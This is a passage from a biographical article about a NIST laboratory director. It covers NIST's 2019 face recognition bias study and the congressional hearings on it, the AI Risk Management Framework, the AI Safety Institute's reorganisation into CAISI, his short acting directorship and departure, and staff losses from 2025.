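Most one-to-many algorithms also had higher false match rates for some groups. The team detected no such differences in a few of the most accurate algorithms, including NEC-3 from the Japanese company NEC, though differences too small for the test to measure may have existed.

### The dispute over borders and policing

Members of Congress were soon arguing about the study. Bennie Thompson, the Democratic chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether it should stop using such algorithms, ExecutiveGov reported. At the committee's hearing on 6 February 2020, he said that algorithms misidentified African American and Asian American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. Mike Rogers, the senior Republican, replied that NIST had found no statistically detectable bias in the algorithm the department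 was adopting.

Romine qualified both claims in his answers. He said that the large differences came from one-to-one tests, and that the best one-to-many algorithms had undetectable differences but most one-to-many algorithms did not. NIST had tested algorithms from NEC, but he could not verify that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that checks travellers, used the same ones.

John Wagner of CBP then told the committee that the agency was still using an earlier NEC version and planned to switch to NEC-3 the following month. Rogers was therefore describing a system that CBP had not yet adopted. Thompson was applying a verification result to a system that searched a gallery of at most a few thousand travellers.

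Wagner said the system matched 97 to 98 per cent of travellers. He knew of no false matches but said there might be a few. When the system found no match, an officer checked the passport by hand. But NIST's test covered only the algorithm. Representative Yvette Clarke cited an airport trial in which the system captured a usable image of only 80 per cent of travellers, compared with the 97 per cent expected, mostly because airlines went back to manual checks to speed up boarding.

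Rogers also put two papers defending the technology into the House Committee on Homeland Security's record. In one, Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated how a leading algorithm would have performed in San Diego, where police made 25,102 searches in 2018. They calculated that it would have produced 13 false matches and missed 33 correct ones if half of the people searched for were in the database and the threshold allowed one false match per 1,000 searches for people who were not. The estimate assumes photographs as good as NIST's, but police often have only a frame from a security camera.

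The other paper, by Parker, argued that differences in false match rates between demographic groups do not matter in police investigations, because every search gives a human examiner the same number of candidates to review. He added that US police had used the technology for more than a decade without any example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest. A counterexample became public in June 2020. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, that January for a theft he did not commit, after a face recognition search produced his driving licence photograph. Human review is a safeguard, and NIST's research had found that trained examiners and algorithms do best together, but its effectiveness depends on the examiner's skill and on detectives looking for other evidence.

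Critics also objected to police use for reasons other than accuracy. At the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing *Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2017), Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law said that half of American adults were already in a face recognition network used by police. His team had found 52 police agencies that had used the technology, and none required a warrant. A more accurate algorithm would make this surveillance more effective, so NIST's tests cannot settle whether it should be legal.

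NIST still tests face recognition algorithms continuously, and since 2023 it has called the program the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. In its 2025 results, the leading algorithms missed fewer matches than those of 2019, but the false match rates of many verification algorithms still differed by a factor of ten or more between demographic groups. The central finding of 2019 therefore holds for much of the field, and buyers still have to check the particular algorithm.

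### Romine before Congress

Romine testified about biometrics to House committees at least six times.

| Date | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2017 | Oversight and Government Reform | Police use of face recognition |
| 4 June 2019 | Oversight and Reform | Government use of face recognition |
| 10 July 2019 | Homeland Security | Biometrics at the Department of Homeland Security |
| 15 January 2020 | Oversight and Reform | Commercial face recognition |
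| 6 February 2020 | Homeland Security | The department's biometrics again |
| 29 June 2022 | Science, Space, and Technology (investigations subcommittee) | Biometrics and privacy |

He also appeared at House science hearings on cybersecurity, including one in 2015 after the theft of federal personnel records and one in 2017 after the WannaCry attack, which locked computers around the world for ransom.

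Members of Congress with very different aims used NIST's work. Elijah Cummings, who chaired the June 2019 hearing, entered three NIST reports into its record, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). That record also contains a coalition's letter calling for a federal moratorium. The committee's record of the January 2020 hearing, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020), includes an American Civil Liberties Union report that Amazon's software had falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots.

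In 2017 Romine mostly described NIST's standards and tests, and mentioned age and gender only as examples of characteristics that could affect accuracy. By July 2019 differences in accuracy between groups had become a main topic. He told the Homeland Security committee that these differences were shrinking but that exactly equal performance was unlikely, according to Biometric Update. He promised a report for that autumn, and NIST published it on 19 December.

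In February 2020, Romine wrote that people should not think of face recognition as always accurate or always error-prone. Because algorithms vary widely, he considered it more useful to ask how a particular one performs and what happens when it makes a mistake. He usually used the term "demographic differentials" for what he said people commonly call bias. He readily agreed with Representative Sheila Jackson Lee that a developer's own bias could affect how software treats different people.

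He was careful when asked about things NIST had not measured. Representative Al Green asked whether improving accuracy for one group necessarily reduced it for another, and Romine replied he did not know. He mentioned training data as a possible cause of the differences in accuracy between groups but called this speculation. When another member asked whether federal police agencies used the best algorithms, he said he had no way to verify that.

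Romine said less about regulation. He told Thompson that NIST's measurements help lawmakers and operators quantify risk, and that operators have to manage it. He said that access to a phone carries different risks from access to critical infrastructure. His answer left open who should make operators manage the risk properly. His written statement favoured voluntary standards developed with industry, but agencies already had to prefer these under federal law, so it reveals little about his own opinion.

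He also said that NIST gave developers test results but not specific recommendations for improving their products. Grother's team had gone somewhat further in its report, suggesting research on higher thresholds, more diverse training data and combining face with iris recognition.

Romine's 2022 testimony was mainly about privacy. ID Tech Wire reported that he connected privacy with human autonomy, dignity and civil rights, and said that NIST had made privacy research and guidance a priority. In his written statement, *Privacy in the Age of Biometrics* (Romine, 2022), he said that he was testifying "on behalf of NIST". Government departments clear such statements with the White House budget office before a hearing. The statements are good evidence of NIST's position, but his unscripted answers better show how he thought.

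### From measurement to AI standards

NIST applied the same approach to AI more generally. In February 2019 President Trump ordered the agency to write a plan for federal work on AI standards, and NIST delivered it that August. The plan identified nine areas that needed standards, including terminology, data, performance testing, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. It recommended better coordination between agencies, more research on how to measure trustworthiness, partnerships with industry and more work with other countries. It also warned that setting a standard too early can lock in immature technology.

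In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, Congress gave NIST the more specific task of developing a voluntary risk management framework within two years. NIST held public workshops and published two drafts for comment, much as it had done for the Cybersecurity Framework. It issued the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, a few weeks late.

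Elham Tabassi, ITL's chief of staff, led the work. In her statement to a House subcommittee on 29 September 2022, she said she headed NIST's programme on trustworthy and responsible AI (Tabassi (2022), in *Trustworthy AI*). She represented NIST again at a hearing on AI risk in October 2023. Romine directed the laboratory throughout the drafting, but the framework is better credited to Tabassi's team and the many outside contributors.

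The framework has four functions. An airport that wants to use face recognition at boarding gates could apply them like this:

| Function | What the airport does |
|---|---|
| Govern | Decides who is responsible for the system and who can switch it off |
| Map | Works out whom the system affects and what happens after each kind of error |
| Measure | Tests false and missed matches for different groups, using its own cameras |
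| Manage | Adjusts the threshold, keeps a manual passport check, or abandons the system |

The third row is close to the 2019 face recognition study's advice that owners test their algorithm on their own images.

The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
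- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

These can conflict. For example, to check whether face recognition is fair, the airport needs to know the race, sex and age of the people in its test photographs, which means collecting more personal information. NIST does not say how to settle such conflicts or set an acceptable level of risk.

That freedom is the main weakness of voluntary guidance. A company can ignore the framework, or complete all the paperwork and still accept a serious risk to other people. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House hearing that his firm followed many of NIST's recommendations, according to News From The States. But careful companies are the most likely to volunteer, and the others pose a greater risk to the public.

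Defenders of the framework can reply that lawmakers can attach legal consequences to it without writing the technical details themselves, and that NIST can update those details faster than a legislature can amend a law. Colorado's 2024 AI law made the framework a benchmark for managing risk, although legislators postponed the law's start in 2025. A Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026 offers a defence to companies that find and correct a violation while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI. This defence gives companies a reason to follow the guidance only if they expect the state to enforce the law.

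NIST published that guidance, a companion to the framework, in July 2024. It covers 12 risks of systems that produce text, images and other content, including confident false statements and help with making weapons.

In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. A voluntary framework depends on users seeing it as technically neutral. Such changes could weaken it even among companies that agree with them, because the next administration may reverse them.

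## Laboratory oversight, acting directorship and departure, 2023–2025

In late February 2023, about a month after ITL published the AI Risk Management Framework, Romine left the laboratory to become ADLP for the second time, this time as a permanent appointment. His predecessor, Jim Olthoff, took the new job of chief metrologist, or head measurement scientist, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2023).

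Romine now oversaw six laboratories under NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Since his first spell in the post, NIST had gained a communications technology laboratory and no longer had a separate centre for nanoscale science. Half the laboratories were changing leaders. ITL and the communications laboratory were getting acting directors, and the head of the neutron research centre was about to leave for Oak Ridge, Romine's former employer.

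### Successors at ITL

James St. Pierre, Romine's deputy at ITL, ran the laboratory for about a year. He was still acting director on 25 October 2023, when he gave the presentation *NIST ITL Lab Updates* (St. Pierre, 2023). In February 2024, *NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT)* (Locascio, 2024) listed Kevin Stine as director, pending approval by the Commerce Department. NIST announced the appointment on 20 March 2024.

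Stine had been the first chief information security officer of the Food and Drug Administration before he joined NIST in 2006. From 2015 he ran ITL's Applied Cybersecurity Division, where he oversaw the development of the Cybersecurity Framework. His degree was in information systems management, whereas Romine had come to the job from mathematical research.

### Safety, buildings and semiconductors

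Little of Romine's work as ADLP is publicly documented, and the clearest record concerns safety. In September 2022 a person fell 12 feet from a research structure in NIST's fire laboratory and died. NIST completed its investigation in April 2023, making 22 recommendations about the incident itself and finding weaknesses in its safety management and safety culture. Federal workplace inspectors found three serious violations, all involving fall protection.

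NIST's senior managers spent two days discussing safety, and three weeks later they met again with Romine to share good practice, according to NIST's minutes for June 2023. Locascio set up a separate team to track the improvements, so it is unclear how much of the programme Romine ran himself. But he oversaw the laboratory directors, who had to change how their staff worked.

By October 2024, two laboratory managers were describing a shift from reviewing paperwork to watching experiments. NIST had also started to hire contractors for dangerous tasks such as climbing towers. The figures do not clearly show whether the laboratories became safer. In mid-2023, reported injuries were up by more than 60 per cent, which NIST attributed to staff returning to the site after the pandemic. Reports of near misses had tripled, but that may only mean people had become more willing to report them.

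In February 2023 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that poor facilities were keeping NIST from achieving its mission and wasting researchers' time. In his next budget, the president asked for $262 million for construction and repairs, almost double the previous amount but far below the annual amount the National Academies had recommended for the following decade.

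NIST was also taking on a large new programme. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $50 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $11 billion for research and development. Marla Dowell, who had led the communications laboratory, took charge of the part devoted to measurement. By October 2024, her programme had given more than $190 million to over 40 project teams at NIST. It belonged to the separate CHIPS organisation but relied on scientists from the laboratories that Romine oversaw.

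In October 2024, Romine and Locascio led an advisory committee discussion on how fields such as AI, quantum science and biotechnology were converging. In his only recorded remark at the meeting, Romine said that the laboratories were working together across disciplines and bringing AI into many of them. The remark is too general to show what he wanted to change. The group's examples, unattributed in NIST's minutes, included protecting genetic data from theft and using a quantum computer to generate training data for AI.

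### The US AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute, the best-known addition to NIST in these years, in response to President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly was appointed its director on 7 February 2024, according to Nextgov's *NIST's new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024). In June 2024 she told NIST's advisers that the institute's mission was to advance the science of AI safety and get people to put that science into practice (NIST, 2024).

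Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on the AI Risk Management Framework, became the institute's chief technology officer. She had most recently been ITL's associate director for emerging technologies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Adam Russell, who directed an AI research division at the University of Southern California, joined as chief vision officer.

In October 2024 Locascio divided NIST's work on AI into three programmes:

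| Programme | Who ran it | Work |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Innovation Lab | ITL | Research on how to test and evaluate AI, building on the AI Risk Management Framework |
| US AI Safety Institute | Elizabeth Kelly | Tests and guidelines for the safe release of AI, with companies and other countries |
| AI in measurement science and services | Several laboratories | Using AI in fields such as manufacturing, communications, biology and materials science |

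Romine oversaw the laboratories responsible for the first and third programmes. The institute had its own leadership, and Locascio presented its work to the committee. There is no evidence that Kelly reported to Romine or that Romine shaped the institute's tests, although as the director's deputy Romine must have dealt with the institute.

The committee also discussed whether evaluating companies' AI models might turn NIST into a regulator.

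### Acting director, January 2025

Locascio told the committee at the same October meeting that she was leaving to run the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. The president appoints NIST's director and the Senate must confirm the choice, so a permanent successor was at least months away. A Commerce Department spokesperson said the ADLP performs the director's duties "if that need arises", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Director Laurie Locascio Stepping Down in January*. Romine already held that post, so he became acting director without the White House having to select him.

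A newsletter from NIST (2025) dated Locascio's departure to 28 December 2024 and named Romine as acting director. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2025) dates his appointment from 1 January 2025. The three days between may be a formality, since Locascio's term could have officially run to the end of the year.

Craig Burkhardt replaced him on or about 20 January, the day of President Donald Trump's second inauguration. Burkhardt, a lawyer, had been the Commerce Department's chief counsel for technology from 2003 to 2006 and had supervised the legal work for NIST's investigation of the World Trade Center disaster. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Craig Burkhardt*, he returned in January 2025 as a White House appointee, serving as deputy director and also as acting director while the director's post was vacant.

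Romine had led the agency for less than three weeks, the shortest acting directorship in at least 50 years. Olthoff had been acting director for 15 months in 2021 and 2022, after the previous change of president. Romine's term was shorter because the new administration had a deputy director ready to start in 2025.

There is no sign that Romine made any major decision of his own in those weeks. On 3 January the Commerce Department announced $285 million for a semiconductor institute in North Carolina to work on digital twins, detailed computer models of physical objects or processes. But it had said in November, when Locascio was still director, that it intended to negotiate the award.

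### Departure from NIST

Romine was still on NIST's leadership board on 12 February 2025, according to NIST's minutes of an advisory committee meeting that day, which Burkhardt attended as acting director. S. Shyam Sunder became ADLP on 1 June, and the minutes of the committee's meeting on 10 and 11 June list Sunder among NIST's leaders but not Romine.

So Romine left the post between mid-February and the end of May 2025, a little over two years after he left ITL. The National Academy of Public Administration also gives 2025 as the end of his service as ADLP and lists no later job, which suggests that he retired.

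NIST does not appear to have published the exact date of Romine's departure or a reason for it. MeriTalk reported Sunder's appointment without mentioning Romine or explaining why the post was open. That spring, federal employees received several offers to resign or retire early, and many at NIST accepted, but there is no evidence that Romine did. He had worked in government research since 1986 and may have left for other reasons.

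The Commerce Department's online biography still described Romine as the ADLP long after Sunder had replaced him.

The National Academy of Public Administration, whose members include former cabinet officers, governors and scholars, had honoured him with a fellowship in 2024. He was one of 42 new fellows that year, joining nearly 1,000 existing ones, according to NIST's notice of October 2024. No later employment or research by Romine is on public record.

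Sunder, his successor, had more than 30 years of leadership experience at NIST and had been the founding director of its Engineering Laboratory. At the June meeting he presented plans for two centres to speed up the adoption of new technology, one for AI and one for quantum science. Each was to produce results within three or four years. The plans fitted the new administration's priorities. Committee members asked how NIST would balance the pressure for quick results with long-term research.

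### Staff losses from 2025

The first dismissals came in March 2025, more than a month after Romine's time as acting director ended. Axios reported that NIST let go of 73 probationary employees, who were new to their jobs and had weaker protection against dismissal. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and none were technical staff.

The voluntary departures did more damage to ITL. Matthew Scholl, chief of its Computer Security Division, left on 30 April. Two of the division's group leaders and about ten other employees left in the same round. The division had 95 federal employees in February and lost more than a fifth of them within a few months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its cryptography team, which runs the post-quantum encryption work, lost only one person, and one source described it as still "very solid".

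Stine told a federal advisory board that ITL had 289 employees by early 2026. It had lost about 89 in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory was about a fifth smaller than when Romine took it over in 2011. NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions, probably about a fifth of its workforce, given that it had sent a safety survey to 3,440 federal employees around the start of 2023.

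The loss of staff affected the programme that checks whether commercial products use encryption correctly before the government buys them. Junior staff used to do much of this work, which involves reading hundreds of pages of technical documents for each product. In a sample of 30 recent cases, validation took an average of 348 days. NIST had still cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and David Hawes, who manages the programme, said it did so "in spite of the loss" of staff. Any delay matters more now because agencies cannot move to post-quantum encryption until NIST has validated products that contain it.

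Trump had proposed cutting $325 million from NIST's $1.2 billion budget, but the spending bill before Congress in early 2026 would have cut $13 million from the laboratories. Stine called these "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals. He said ITL would concentrate on emerging technologies and the administration's priorities.

### A new AI centre and a new director

In June 2025, just after Sunder succeeded Romine, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, CAISI would remain part of NIST and be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

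The institute continued testing models in partnership with their developers, but its stated purpose changed. Kelly had put safety first when presenting a year earlier, while Burkhardt spoke of "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems".

ITL kept its own AI programme and was to work with CAISI and companies in the planned AI centre. In March 2026 the programme's aims still included better ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy, and a newer aim was to help the United States "dominate" in technical standards for AI (NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update*, 2026).

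NIST had no permanent director for a year and a half after Locascio left. By March 2026 the president had nominated Arvind Raman, dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST's *Organizational Updates* (2026). Raman took over from Burkhardt on 30 June 2026 as the agency's 18th director.
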